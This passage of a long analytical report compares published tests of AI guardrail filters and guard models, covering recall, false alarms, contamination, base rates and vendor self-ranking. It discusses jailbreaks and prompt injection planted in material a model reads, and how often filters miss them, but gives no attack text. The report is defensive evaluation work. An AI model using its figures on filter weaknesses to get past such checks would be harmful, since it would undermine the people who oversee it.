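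The result for messaging is harder to excuse because hate and violence are common concerns there. But the companies' rules also cover matters such as impersonation, which many filters detect poorly. Across all 19 filters that Kang and colleagues tested, the average F1 on Instagram's rules was 0.72 for hate speech and 0.27 for misrepresenting one's identity. WildGuard had high recall on messaging, but its F1 of 0.76 suggests that it wrongly flagged about a third or more of the harmless texts.

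Performance also varies between versions of the same guard model, so a recommendation to use "Llama Guard" is ambiguous without a version number. On Instagram's rules, Llama Guard's average F1 rose from 0.29 for the first version to 0.61 for the fourth. But on prompts that break rules based on the EU AI Act, recall fell from 53% for Llama Guard 2 to 4% for Llama Guard 4.

Kang and colleagues also found that filters did better on conversations than on single requests. They compared the two in code generation and cybersecurity, leaving out the weakest filters. In each area, at least 12 of the remaining 14 filters had a higher F1 on conversations, probably because the surrounding messages make the user's intention clearer. A deployer that sends its filter only the latest message may therefore get worse results than the headline score suggests.

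Unsafe instructions to agents may be even harder to detect. *SafePro* (2026) tested two recent guard models on unsafe instructions for agents that do professional work. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard 20B detected 51% of the instructions and Qwen3Guard 8B detected 11%. The models that ran the agents did much better when asked to judge the same instructions. Filters also did worse on prompts written to evade them in every area that Kang and colleagues tested.

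Two of Kang's co-authors are affiliated with Virtue AI, which sells AI security products, though none is among the 19 filters. Choi and colleagues have a more direct interest, because their own guard model scored highest in their test.

### A leaderboard and its use in marketing

Bassani and Sanchez work at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house research service. Their benchmark, GuardBench, combines 40 datasets, some of them in French, German, Italian and Spanish, and comes with free software that lets others repeat the tests. In 2025 they added a public leaderboard, and developers can contact them to have their results included.

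IBM Research's *IBM's safety checkers top a new AI benchmark* reports that IBM's Granite Guardian models took six of the top ten places. The best four Granite Guardian models scored 85% or 86%, while models from NVIDIA and Meta, the only other companies in the top ten, scored between 76% and 82%. IBM had trained Granite Guardian only on English, so its success on a test that included four other languages is a good sign.

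This is better evidence than most advisories offer, because researchers outside IBM designed the test and chose the data. But IBM does not explain what the percentages measure. They are F1 scores, the only measure on the leaderboard. Bassani and Sanchez rejected a measure that covers all thresholds because they found it gave too much weight to precision and too little to recall.

Very different filters can have the same F1 score of 0.86. On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless texts, one filter could catch 76% of the harmful texts and wrongly flag under 1% of the harmless ones, while another could catch 95% and wrongly flag 26%. A company with a public chatbot might consider only the first, and a service for children might prefer the second. A copy of the leaderboard from May 2025 listed the detailed results that would help them choose as "coming soon".

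Leaderboard rank also doesn't reflect speed. Wang and colleagues propose security, utility and efficiency as criteria, and F1 covers only parts of the first two. IBM discusses speed separately. Its researchers cut one Granite Guardian model from 8 billion to 5 billion parameters, which made it 1.4 times faster without loss of accuracy. A deployer might benefit more from that speedup than from an extra point on the leaderboard.

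Researchers and vendors use different datasets and measures. *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, which the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis produced with NVIDIA, says there is no common standard for evaluating guardrail models. An adviser therefore can't rank tools by comparing scores from different announcements.

### When a filter has practised on the test

Contamination is overlap between a filter's training data and the data used to test it. It raises the score because the filter may have learned the answers in training. The developers of the guard models WildGuard and Aegis also released datasets, and Hu's comparison includes items from both. Hu therefore marks these two cases and, for some measures, reports results with and without the overlap.

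The overlap can't explain WildGuard's lead in Hu's comparison. WildGuard's miss rate is an average over six benchmarks, and only one of them shares WildGuard's name and training data. Even if WildGuard missed nothing on that benchmark, its average miss rate on the other five would be at most 13%, still far below Llama Guard 3's 35%. This calculation doesn't account for any overlap that Hu couldn't document.

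For many models, nobody outside the company can check whether the training data included public benchmarks. *TRACE* lists the training data of the guard models it compares. WildGuard was trained on a public collection of 86,759 examples, but the entry for Llama Guard 4 says only "in-house data" and gives no number of examples. Researchers therefore can't confirm whether Meta kept every public benchmark out of that data.

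A filter can also score higher on a test after training on similar texts, even if none are identical. Choi and colleagues produced the specialised training and test prompts for ExpGuard by much the same method. When they left the specialised prompts out of training, the model's F1 on the test fell from 0.93 to 0.85, almost the same as WildGuard's 0.84. Nearly all of ExpGuard's lead over WildGuard therefore comes from training on those prompts. The model may have learned about finance, medicine and law, which would help a bank, or it may have learned how GPT-4o phrases a harmful prompt, which would help much less with real customers. A test with prompts from a different source, such as a bank's fraud investigators, could distinguish between these explanations.

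### When the deployer has a different policy

Two careful people can label the same text differently because they apply different policies. Choi and colleagues label as harmful a prompt that asks how to make a risk-free profit from arbitrage betting, or betting on every outcome of an event at bookmakers whose odds differ. They acknowledge that this isn't always illegal but add that many betting platforms forbid it. A betting platform would probably want its filter to flag the prompt. A website that compares bookmakers' odds might publish the answer, so allowing the prompt would be correct there despite the "harmful" label.

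In Harsh and colleagues' test, Llama Guard 4 caught 81% of violent texts but only 12% of profane ones, and its overall recall was 33%. Profanity isn't on the list of hazards that Meta trained it to detect. The 12% figure matters for a children's game that bans swearing, but not for a deployer who doesn't mind it. The overall recall is also a poor guide for that deployer, because profanity, harassment and other rude language make up a large part of the test.

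Moving the line between harmful and harmless can change a guard model's score even more. Harsh and colleagues checked the same Qwen3Guard verdicts against several cut-offs for Perspective's toxicity scores. At a cut-off of 0.3, 91% of all texts in the test counted as unsafe, and Qwen3Guard's precision was 97%. At 0.7, 24% counted as unsafe, and its precision was 34%.

Some labels are questionable even under the benchmark's own policy. Hu had two language models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, relabel 25 items from each of six benchmarks. For five benchmarks, the new labels closely matched the originals. For Aegis, each model's labels differed from the originals on about four or five of the 25 items, although the two models' labels nearly always matched each other. If the new labels are right, a perfect filter would be marked wrong on nearly a fifth of those items. The sample is small, and two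 language models can make the same mistake, but small differences between filters' scores on Aegis probably don't mean much.

Some newer guard models let a deployer write the policy. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* describes models trained to label content under any policy they receive. That removes the mismatch in principle, but a benchmark measures only how well the model applies the benchmark's own policy. A deployer who writes a different policy needs new labelled texts to test how well the model applies it.

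### When the test has too many attacks

Harmful texts make up 55% of Harsh and colleagues' test and about half of Safety-Flag and Poly-Guard. They usually make up a far smaller share of real traffic, and precision falls steeply as they become rarer. Researchers have good reason to include so many, because measuring recall takes hundreds of harmful texts. If one prompt in a thousand were harmful, a realistic sample would need 600,000 prompts to include 600 harmful ones.

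The share of harmful texts also affects which filter is best. Hu gives a formula for comparing filters:

cost = (1 − π) × false positive rate + π × λ × miss rate

Here π is the share of harmful texts and λ is the number of false alarms that are as bad as one miss. If the two errors are equally bad (λ = 1), Hu's figures imply that ShieldGemma makes the fewest errors of the four guard models when fewer than about 6% of texts are harmful. Llama Guard 3 makes the fewest from there to about 26%, and WildGuard above that. ShieldGemma misses half of all harmful texts, but it does best when they are rare because it raises few false alarms.

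Most deployers would consider a miss much worse than a false alarm. If one text in a thousand is harmful, none of the four filters is better than having no filter unless a miss is at least as bad as about 73 false alarms. Llama Guard 3 is the best of the four from there until a miss is as bad as about 350 false alarms, when WildGuard becomes better. People running a refund assistant and people running a helpline for teenagers could reasonably choose different filters from the same table.

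These numbers are only rough guides because Hu's harmless items include many that earlier researchers wrote to provoke false alarms, such as innocent questions containing violent words. A filter will probably flag a smaller share of prompts from a shop's ordinary customers, which would make it worth using at a lower λ. The shop needs the false positive rate on its own prompts to find its break-even point.

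### What an adviser could have learned, and when

GuardBench, published in November 2024, found that a general-purpose model could compete with guard models of similar size. That gave advisers a reason to question whether clients should buy a specialised filter. Thoughtworks had recommended guardrails for every application a month earlier, so it could not have used the published paper.

Poly-Guard appeared in June 2025, and Kang and colleagues later published it at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. In its tests, Azure's content filter caught almost none of the harmful prompts in banking and law, and Amazon's missed about half or more. Advisers could have warned banks and law firms of this five months before Thoughtworks moved NeMo Guardrails to Adopt and six months before KuppingerCole ranked guardrail vendors. Neither publication had to mention Poly-Guard, but both could have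 told readers that the share of harmful prompts a filter catches depends heavily on the subject, ranging from 27% to 80% for Amazon's.

Since ExpGuard came out in March 2026, advisers have also had recall figures at a fixed, low false positive rate. Harsh and colleagues followed in May and Hu in September. An adviser who had read all three papers would no longer quote a single accuracy figure for a filter. They would give its version and threshold and report misses and false alarms separately, which doesn't require them to run any tests.

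Advisers also have a fair excuse for not citing these papers more often, because many of the products they rate aren't in them. Safety-Flag, ExpGuard, Poly-Guard and Harsh and colleagues' comparison include filters from only two, IBM and Microsoft, of the nine vendors KuppingerCole ranked. None of the four papers tests NeMo Guardrails as a complete toolkit, though some include NVIDIA guard models that a deployer could run inside it.

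The papers also focus on harmful content, while most advisories put prompt injection first. Harsh and colleagues deliberately left out security topics. A planted instruction to forward an email may contain nothing violent, hateful or illegal, so a filter's good score on harmful content is weak evidence that it would catch such an instruction.

In *CorrectGuard*, Microsoft researchers Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) ran three open guard models on 13 public datasets, four of which contain instructions planted in material that a model reads. Averaged over the datasets, the models missed between 46% and 59% of the texts they should have flagged and wrongly flagged 6% to 10% of the others. The models' developers may not have trained them for all of these attacks, so the error rates may partly reflect using filters for a job they weren't built for. Buyers can easily make the same mistake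 when an advisory describes every product as a guardrail.

An adviser cannot work out a particular deployer's miss rate from published research, because each deployer has its own customers, policy and threshold, and its main model will refuse some of the harmful prompts that its filter lets through. Faulkner and colleagues warn that benchmark results may be a poor estimate of performance in production. A deployer could check the filter on real prompts, but some companies have promised customers that nobody will read what they type.

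Faulkner and colleagues suggest having a second model estimate whether each of the filter's decisions was correct. They train or prompt this model with public data, so nobody has to read customers' prompts. In their tests, its estimates were up to 25 percentage points more accurate than assuming that the filter was always right. But the improvement varied greatly between datasets, and a deployer that can't read its own traffic can't tell which dataset its customers' prompts most resemble. The deployer could instead ask staff to write a few hundred harmless and harmful prompts, although staff may not write the way customers do.

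## Tests run by vendors, tool authors and consultancies

Companies that sell guardrails or advise on them have tested many of the commercial filters that academics leave out. They publish error rates for products from AWS, Microsoft, Google, Cisco and Lakera, and a deployer looking for error rates will probably find these figures before any research paper. Some of these companies included a filter of their own, and every company that did so ranked its own filter first.

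### Testers without a filter in the ranking

Unit 42 is the threat research team of Palo Alto Networks, which sells AI security products. Its *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?* reports a test, completed by March 2025, of the filters built into three cloud platforms. The researchers set every filter to its strictest level, used the same language model on each platform, and sent 1,000 harmless prompts and 123 jailbreaks that had all succeeded in earlier research.

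| | Jailbreaks blocked at input | Harmless prompts blocked at input |
|---|---|---|
| Platform 1 | 53% | 0.1% |
| Platform 2 | 91% | 0.6% |
| Platform 3 | 92% | 13.1% |

Platform 3 blocked two more jailbreaks than Platform 2, but also 125 more harmless prompts. Of the 131 harmless prompts it blocked, 95 were maths questions and 25 were requests to review code, so these errors would have affected a maths tutoring service far more than a photography site. The three output filters blocked two replies, one reply and none, but in many cases the model had already refused, so there was nothing to block.

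Unit 42 didn't test Palo Alto Networks' own products. It withheld the names of the platforms it tested to stay impartial, so nobody can use the results to choose one. The article still serves Palo Alto Networks commercially, because gaps in the platforms' built-in filters are a reason to buy an extra product, and Unit 42 mentions that the company sells such products.

TrueFoundry sells a gateway to other companies' filters, so it can earn money whichever filter a customer picks. *Benchmarking LLM Guardrail Providers*, which Kumar wrote for the company, reports results on three tasks, with 400 samples for each. Only the content moderation task compared providers. OpenAI's moderation service had an F1 of 0.90, Azure AI Content Safety 0.76 and PromptFoo 0.59. Azure was the only provider tested on personal information, and Pangea the only one tested on prompt injection. Kumar concludes that no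 single provider wins across all tasks, but no provider was tested on all three.

Pangea caught 99% of the injection attempts. Kumar warns that it will "occasionally flag" legitimate questions about security. The article never states the false positive rate, but Pangea's recall and precision imply that it flagged 66 of the 200 harmless prompts, or about one in three, which is more than occasional. Kumar chose these prompts to resemble attacks, so Pangea would probably flag ordinary customers less often.

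Kumar also labelled the samples separately for each provider, arguing that providers may legitimately disagree about edge cases, so the same text could count as harmful for one filter and harmless for another. This seems to have made little difference in content moderation, where all three sets of scores fit a single split of 162 harmful texts and 238 safe ones.

### What a consultancy can measure

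The AI consultancy ML6 has published the most useful of these tests for a deployer choosing between large vendors. *Inside AI Guardrails* (Sendín, 2026) ran about 80,000 Dutch prompts through four services at their default or near-default settings. Of these prompts, 37% were harmful, mostly prompt injections and attempts to get around a policy.

| Service | Recall | False positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
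| Cisco AI Defense | 84.3% | 8.9% | 0.845 |
| Google Cloud Model Armor | 84.6% | 15.5% | 0.802 |
| Azure Content Safety and Prompt Shield | 63.8% | 10.9% | 0.700 |
| AWS Bedrock Guardrails | 32.7% | 6.9% | 0.453 |

Cisco's lead doesn't depend on using F1 as the measure. Its filter missed fewer attacks and raised fewer false alarms than Azure's, and it caught almost the same share of attacks as Google's with far fewer false alarms. AWS's filter had the lowest false positive rate. That advantage would outweigh its misses only where attacks are so rare that the deployer would do better still with no filter. At one attack per 1,000 prompts, Cisco's filter would raise about 105 false alarms for each attack it caught, if ordinary customers' prompts set it off as often as the harmless prompts in this data did.

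The results may not apply elsewhere, because Sendín deliberately included ambiguous prompts and frustrated customers. Dutch also adds its own difficulties. For example, "hoe" means "how", but a filter built for English may flag it as an insult. A company with English-speaking customers can't assume that the four services would rank in the same order.

Sendín describes where the prompts came from but not who labelled them or how many are variations on the same few attacks. The author's biography lists industry collaboration with Cisco, among other organisations, without explaining what it involved. The collaboration may have had nothing to do with AI Defense, but describing it next to the results would have let readers judge for themselves.

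The test shows that an adviser can measure filters without a laboratory. Processing the whole dataset took about ten minutes with Cisco and two hours with AWS. At AWS's published price for content filtering, checking 80,000 short prompts costs about $12. Writing and labelling the prompts takes much more work. ML6 created them using its own red-teaming experience and input from Dutch-speaking engineers. Thoughtworks has engineers who could do the same, and an analyst firm could hire engineers to do it.

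An adviser could also run a test with much less data. A thousand attacks would give a margin of error of about three percentage points on recall, which is small enough to distinguish Azure from the services above and below it in Sendín's results. Advisers can reasonably object that results based on one client's language and customers may mislead another client, but they could include that warning beside the figures, as Sendín does.

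### Two rankings that depend on false alarms

GuardionAI sells a filter called ModernGuard and publishes a leaderboard, *Agent Security Benchmark*, on which ModernGuard comes first. GuardionAI ranks the filters by F1 and says that a higher score means "stronger protection". It switched on only the filters for prompt attacks and set them to medium or medium-high sensitivity. The attacks included single messages, conversations that escalated gradually and automated attacks that adapted to the model's replies.

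The published figures imply that attacks made up somewhat more than half of the test. The last two columns below show the results recalculated for traffic with one attack per 1,000 prompts, with each filter's recall and false positive rate unchanged.

| Filter | F1 on the leaderboard | Recall | False positive rate | Precision at 1 in 1,000 | False alarms per attack caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
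| ModernGuard | 0.86 | 84.6% | 16.3% | 0.5% | 192 |
| Azure Prompt Shield | 0.43 | 27.9% | 2.4% | 1.2% | 86 |
| Google Model Armor | 0.19 | 10.7% | 4.7% | 0.2% | 439 |
| AWS Bedrock Guardrails | 0.11 | 5.7% | 0.3% | 1.9% | 53 |

AWS moves from last place to first, and ModernGuard drops to third. Recalculating F1 for the same traffic gives the same order as precision, so the winner changes even if GuardionAI keeps F1 as its metric. Azure overtakes ModernGuard on F1 once attacks fall below about 4% of prompts.

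AWS's first place is not a good reason to use its filter, which let through 94% of the attacks. If one prompt in 1,000 is an attack, then by Hu's formula for weighing errors, ModernGuard is the best of the four when a missed attack is at least as bad as about 245 false alarms. Azure is best between about 95 and 245, and AWS between 53 and 95. Below 53, the deployer is better off using none of them. A bank whose agent can move money might well consider a missed attack worse than 245 false alarms, but the owner of a recipe assistant almost certainly wouldn't.

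The results may also be out of date. The same page ranks Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro among the top four language models, which suggests the tests were run in 2025. AWS has probably updated its filter since then. Four of the eight guardrails on the full leaderboard, including Lakera Guard, have no scores.

NeuralTrust made a similar comparison in July 2026, using 21,600 prompts in nine languages, half of them jailbreaks. The company reports that its filter beats AWS's by 18 percentage points and Azure's by 59 "at matched false-positive rates". Filters should be compared at matched rates, but the rates in NeuralTrust's results differ. Its filter detected 92% of the jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless prompts, about 250 of them. AWS's filter, at its most sensitive setting, detected 74% with a false positive rate that rounds to 0.0%, which means at most five false alarms.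 Azure's filter detected 33%, also with at most five false alarms.

At one attack per 1,000 prompts, NeuralTrust's filter would raise about 25 false alarms for each attack it caught, and AWS's would raise fewer than one. NeuralTrust's is still the better filter for a deployer who considers a missed attack at least as bad as about 130 false alarms. There is less reason to accept the extra false alarms on toxic text, where NeuralTrust's strictest setting detected 88.6% with a 1.5% false positive rate, and AWS's filter detected 88.1% with a rate that again rounds to zero.

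NeuralTrust could make a matched comparison from data it already has. Its filter gives each prompt a score, so the company could raise the threshold until the filter flagged as few harmless prompts as AWS's, then report recall at that threshold. The highest threshold it reports for jailbreaks still flags 2.1% of harmless prompts.

### Why the tester's product comes first

Two 2026 papers also rank their authors' own products. *A Comparative Evaluation of AI Agent Security Guardrails* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares Beijing Caizhi Tech's DKnownAI Guard with AWS, Azure and Lakera Guard, and all its authors give Beijing Caizhi Tech as their affiliation. DKnownAI Guard caught 96.5% of 852 attacks, and Lakera Guard came second with 95.3%. DKnownAI Guard also had the fewest false alarms on 166 harmless prompts, though AWS had only one more.

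*AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) tests a tool of the same name. Yang, an independent researcher, wrote the tool and offers commercial licences for it. AgentTrust checks an agent's tool calls and allows, warns about, blocks or escalates each one. It gave the correct verdict on 95% of 300 invented actions, compared with 82% for DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model that Yang prompted to act as a judge, and 45% for NeMo Guardrails.

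| Tester | What the tester sells | Own filter included? | First place | Own filter's false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 42 | AI security products | No | Names withheld | – |
| Kumar | Gateway to others' filters | No | OpenAI, in content moderation | – |
| Sendín | Consulting | No | Cisco, on F1 | – |
| *Agent Security Benchmark* | ModernGuard | Yes | Own, on F1 | 16.3%, highest of four |
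| NeuralTrust | Guardrails | Yes | Own, on detection and F1 | 2.3% for jailbreaks, highest of three |
| Li and colleagues | DKnownAI Guard | Yes | Own, on both errors | 9.6%, lowest of four |
| Yang | Licences for AgentTrust | Yes | Own, on accuracy | 2.3%, second lowest of four |

All four testers who ranked their own product put it first. If the rankings were random, that would happen about once in 190 times. ExpGuard and LLaDA-Guard also came first in papers by the academics who trained them.

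A company's filter may do well in the company's own test for innocent reasons. A company that expects a certain kind of attack will train its filter to catch it and will also put it in the test. NeuralTrust acknowledges that it built its test around its own categories, and calls the result a home-field advantage. Such a test is useful to a buyer who expects the same attacks. Companies also know best how to configure their own products. And some of the filters may be better, since a small company has little reason to enter this market unless it thinks the cloud providers' filters are weak.

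A company could also try several datasets, thresholds and metrics and report the combination that favours its own product, or leave a competitor's product badly configured. Even if every test were fair, companies that lost might not publish, and that alone could produce a record of four wins out of four.

One published detail that helps to separate these explanations is whether the maker changed the product after seeing the test. Yang reports that AgentTrust reached 96.7% accuracy on a second set of 630 scenarios, but discloses that some of its current rules were written in response to scenarios it had missed, so this is not a result on unseen cases. On the first set, accuracy rose from 44% to 94% in a release that added 46 rules. NeuralTrust ships a new version only if it beats the previous one on the company's benchmark. If its report uses the same benchmark, successive versions will gradually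 come to fit that benchmark, even if no test cases are in the training data.

Readers also need to know how the tester set up competing products. In Yang's test, NeMo Guardrails stopped 96% of safe actions, on a list that included routine commands such as checking a code repository's status. Yang had given NeMo's input check a custom prompt and used DeepSeek-V3 as the model behind it. DeepSeek-V3 on its own, with a different prompt, stopped only 7.5%. Yang attributes NeMo's result to a design meant for chatbots rather than to tuning. But the model was the same in both cases, so most of the difference must come from the prompt or from how Yang connected the model. The 96% figure therefore reflects Yang's configuration and is a poor guide to the toolkit. Yang also planned to test Llama Guard 3 but could not reach its hosting service from mainland China.

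Yang's summary overstates the results. Yang describes AgentTrust as better than DeepSeek-V3 on every dimension, but AgentTrust missed 5.4% of the actions it should have blocked, while DeepSeek-V3 missed 2.3%. When Yang combined the two, misses fell to 0.8% and false alarms rose from 2.3% to 9.0%. Yang recommends the combination where an undetected attack would do serious harm, which is sensible even though the combination lowers the tool's main accuracy figure.

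The results also depend on the detection thresholds. Li and colleagues counted any severity above zero as a detection by Azure, but accepted only high-confidence detections from Lakera Guard. If they had included Lakera's less confident detections, it might have overtaken DKnownAI Guard on recall, though with more false alarms. To their credit, they published these rules, which allows readers to spot the problem.

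The paper's labels are a bigger problem. All 1,018 prompts came from public collections of harmful text, and human reviewers relabelled 166 of them as harmless. Li and colleagues don't say who the reviewers were or whether they knew the filters' verdicts. If the reviewers shared the company's view of what counts as a threat, its filter would have an advantage on these borderline cases. With only 166 harmless prompts, the false positive rates also have a margin of error of around five percentage points, so the differences between the four products' rates may be due to chance.

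*The Most Comprehensive AI Guardrails Benchmark Is Here* is an announcement from Guardrails AI, which makes one of the frameworks that Thoughtworks recommended in 2024. It promises a downloadable report on accuracy and speed, called the AI Guardrails Index, along with the data and code, which would let competitors rerun the test with their own settings. The announcement doesn't name a winner, so the Index is not in the table. Guardrails AI calls the Index the most comprehensive evaluation of its kind, but a buyer should treat that claim as advertising until someone has compared the Index with the others.

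According to Mindgard's *The Guardrail Credibility Gap*, vendors routinely advertise 95% to 98% accuracy and invite customers to test the product. Many customers don't know how to write a realistic attack, so they ask the vendor, which Mindgard calls "marking your own homework". This is a serious problem for Gartner's advice that buyers should estimate the error rates themselves. Mindgard recommends hiring independent specialists to attack the product, a service it sells. It also reports that several customers found a large gap between advertised and actual detection, but these customers may not be typical, because those satisfied with their guardrail have less reason to contact Mindgard.

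### The same two products in four tests

Four of these tests include both AWS and Azure. The testers disagree about which of the two does better, although none has an obvious interest in favoring one over the other.

| Test | AWS recall | Azure recall | AWS false positive rate | Azure false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Agent Security Benchmark* | 5.7% | 27.9% | 0.3% | 2.4% |
| Sendín | 32.7% | 63.8% | 6.9% | 10.9% |
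| NeuralTrust, jailbreaks | 74.1% | 33.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Li and colleagues | 87.2% | 83.9% | 10.2% | 14.5% |

The results for AWS range from 6% to 87%, which is too wide to be chance, and the tests used different settings and prompts. Li and colleagues turned on the filters for prompt attacks and for hate, violence and other harmful content, and counted an alarm from any filter as a detection. They also took their attacks from public collections, which the companies may have used in training. GuardionAI turned on only the prompt-attack filter, and its attacks included long conversations and automated attacks that adapt. Sendín used prompts in Dutch.

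A vendor and a competitor could each honestly quote a different one of these figures for AWS. An adviser who repeats one without naming the attacks and settings used tells the client very little about the product. The false positive rates vary almost as much. Azure wrongly flagged practically none of NeuralTrust's harmless prompts, but one in seven of the harmless prompts in Li and colleagues' test. People had originally collected the prompts in that second group as examples of harmful text.

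### Independent laboratories

At least one commercial laboratory, SecureIQLab, now tests guardrails. F5 commissioned it to test F5's AI Guardrails and has since quoted the 98.36% score in its marketing. KuppingerCole used this test as an example. Testing by an outside laboratory is better than F5 testing its own product, but F5 chose to commission the test, and there is no competitor's score for comparison.

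In a second evaluation, SecureIQLab tested F5's wider platform, which protects web applications, with and without the guardrails. F5 reports that adding the guardrails raised effectiveness against threats aimed at language models from 19% to 97%. The comparison is useful to existing F5 customers because it shows that the rest of the platform stops few of these attacks. Someone still choosing a supplier would want the same figures for other companies' guardrails.

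SecureIQLab set out to run a comparative test that no vendor commissioned. Its *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026) describes 32 scenarios, eight of which check for false positives, such as a guardrail blocking a training document that explains prompt injection or mistaking an invoice number for a password. The laboratory installs each product with the vendor's recommended defaults and repeats each test several times. Vendors then see their preliminary results and can submit evidence that a product was set up wrongly, which NVIDIA had no chance to do in Yang's test.

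The scores combine blocking with logging, so buyers will need separate results for each to work out a miss rate. A product earns 100% for an attack that it blocks and logs, 75% if it blocks without logging, and 25% if it only logs. A guardrail that blocked every attack and logged none would therefore score 75%, the same as one that blocked and logged two thirds of them and only logged the rest. Logging is still valuable to a company investigating a breach.

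SecureIQLab also says that feature checklists cannot establish how well these products work, and KuppingerCole's 2025 ranking used a method close to a checklist. Yet coverage by industry analysts is one way a vendor can qualify for an invitation to the test. A product that analysts overlook may therefore be less likely to get the test results that would bring it to their attention.

SecureIQLab published its test plan before testing began, under a standard set by the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), so it can't change the rules unnoticed to suit the results. AMTSO's register entry, *SecureIQLab AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026), gives 4 April 2026 as the start of testing and 20 July as the publication date. No comparative results appear to have come out.

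NSS Labs, another testing company, has a method but apparently no published results either. NSS Labs (2026) plans to run hundreds of thousands of attack variations and will not show vendors all the test cases in advance, which makes it harder to prepare a product for the test. It will test each product only on the features its maker documents and does not intend to name a single winner. A month before releasing the method, the company published a white paper on guardrail testing. *NSS Labs backs AI guardrail tests amid security fears* (Knowles, 2026) reports that F5, AWS and Microsoft supported the paper. All three sell guardrails. Makers of a product often know best how it can fail, so their help may improve the tests, but NSS Labs will need to show that they had no say in which attacks count.

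## Ratings and measurements compared for the same tools

Nobody appears to have published a study that compares advisers' ratings of guardrails with the tools' measured accuracy. Benchmark researchers compare filters with one another, and advisers' published methods don't require them to check their ratings against tests. Public sources have enough information for a small comparison of eight well-known tools, but a rating and a test that share a product name often cover different things.

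### Eight tools in one table

Most of the verdicts come from three advisers. Thoughtworks (2025) moved NeMo Guardrails to its "Adopt" category in November 2025. In December 2025, Care, writing for KuppingerCole, ranked Microsoft, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks among the overall leaders. In June 2026, Gartner named Palo Alto Networks the company to beat.

No formal rating of Llama Guard or Amazon Bedrock Guardrails was found. The closest substitute for Llama Guard is a "Top 5" list from AIMultiple, a technology research site. For Amazon's service, it is *What's New in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails in 2026* by Mantel Group, a consultancy, which writes that AWS has turned a simple moderation tool into a "comprehensive governance layer". *Guardrails for Amazon Bedrock Show AWS Gets Generative AI*, from the analyst firm The Futurum Group, is similarly positive.

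The measurements come from the academic and commercial tests in the last two sections and from a test by one more consultancy, Wavestone. Its *Benchmark of AI guardrails solutions* reports how nine guardrails at default settings classified prompts from a public collection. A third of the prompts were malicious. The article is undated but was online by 27 November 2025.

Thoughtworks and Care rated the tools at the end of 2025, so the fourth column of the table shows roughly the evidence they could have known about, and the fifth shows later evidence. The ranges cover different subjects or tests.

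| Tool | Verdict | Stated reason | Measured in 2025 | Measured in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeMo Guardrails | Adopt, Thoughtworks, November 2025 | Steady adoption, more features, coverage of common vulnerabilities | Optional jailbreak detector missed most disguised attacks; toolkit flagged every prompt at default settings | Stopped 96% of safe actions in one configuration |
| Llama Guard | In a "Top 5", AIMultiple, undated | Data privacy and control | Version 4: recall 3–76% | Version 4: recall 33%; version 3: recall 65% |
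| Granite Guardian | None found | – | F1 up to 0.90; recall 51–90% | None found |
| Azure Prompt Shields | Overall Leader, Care, December 2025, for Microsoft's whole suite | Scale, integration, detection of jailbreaks and indirect injection | F1 above 0.80 with no false alarms, in a test of Azure Content Safety | Recall 33–84% |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | Praise without a rating, Mantel Group, 2026 | Wider range of functions | Recall 27–80%; F1 above 0.80 in another test | Recall 33–87% |
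| Lakera Guard | "Vendor to watch", unrated, Care, December 2025 | Specialist focus and research | None found | Recall 95% |
| Cisco AI Defense | Overall Leader, Care, December 2025 | Red teaming, enforcement at network level, partner network | None found | Recall 84%, false positive rate 9% |
| Prisma AIRS | Overall Leader, Care, December 2025; "Company to Beat", Gartner, June 2026 | Coverage of the AI lifecycle; acquisitions, installed base, integration | None found | None found |

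IBM's Granite Guardian has been tested but not rated. Care rated IBM for a different product, Guardium AI Security, whose core technology comes from a partner, AllTrue.ai. A buyer who learns that IBM is a Product Leader and that an IBM filter topped a benchmark could easily assume that the rating and the test result support each other.

Microsoft's row has a similar problem, because Care's verdict covers a suite that includes Purview, Entra and Defender, which handle data protection, identity and many kinds of threats. The profile mentions separate models for detecting jailbreaks and indirect injection, which are probably what Microsoft sells as Prompt Shields. A company could deserve first place for the suite even if those two models were mediocre.

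AIMultiple recommends Llama Guard without specifying a version, but in tests by Kang and colleagues, the first version caught 14% of harmful finance prompts and the second caught 83%.

### The reasons behind the verdicts

None of the reasons in the table is a detection rate, but some are still good reasons. A hospital that can't send patients' messages to an outside service may have to run its own filter, and Llama Guard's suitability for that doesn't depend on its recall.

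Care's reason for ranking Microsoft so highly comes closest to a claim about detection. Care calls its ability to detect both jailbreaks and indirect prompt injection "unique", but in the same report Care credits Cisco and NeuralTrust, among others, with detecting both. How often its detectors succeed might set Microsoft apart, but the report doesn't include that figure.

Gartner's reasons, as Palo Alto Networks quotes them, concern the company's market position. One is that Palo Alto Networks can cross-sell its AI security platform to its large installed base. That is a sensible reason to expect the company to win business, which fits a series called AI Vendor Race, but it gives a buyer no information about the platform's misses or false alarms.

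Wavestone is a counterexample, because it tested the tools before advising on them. It recommends Azure Content Safety where users' convenience matters most, because that filter never flagged a legitimate prompt in the tests. It recommends Bedrock Guardrails for critical uses, because that tool blocked the most malicious prompts. Wavestone only partly passes the citation test, since it doesn't name the dataset or give its size, but readers can see how each recommendation follows from the results.

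Wavestone's advice might still mislead a client elsewhere. A Dutch insurer could have followed it and picked Bedrock Guardrails for a critical use. In Sendín's test of June 2026, that service missed two thirds of the harmful Dutch prompts, the most of the four services. Wavestone does suggest configuring guardrails for the specific use.

Wavestone also suggests one tool for reasons other than its measured accuracy. In Wavestone's test, NeMo Guardrails marked every prompt as malicious, which makes a filter useless. It still scored an F1 of 0.50 because a third of the prompts were malicious. Wavestone nonetheless suggests the toolkit for companies that run everything on their own servers or need advanced customisation. It reports both the bad result and the separate reasons for its suggestion, so a reader won't take the suggestion as praise for the default filter.

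### Whether ratings moved after results

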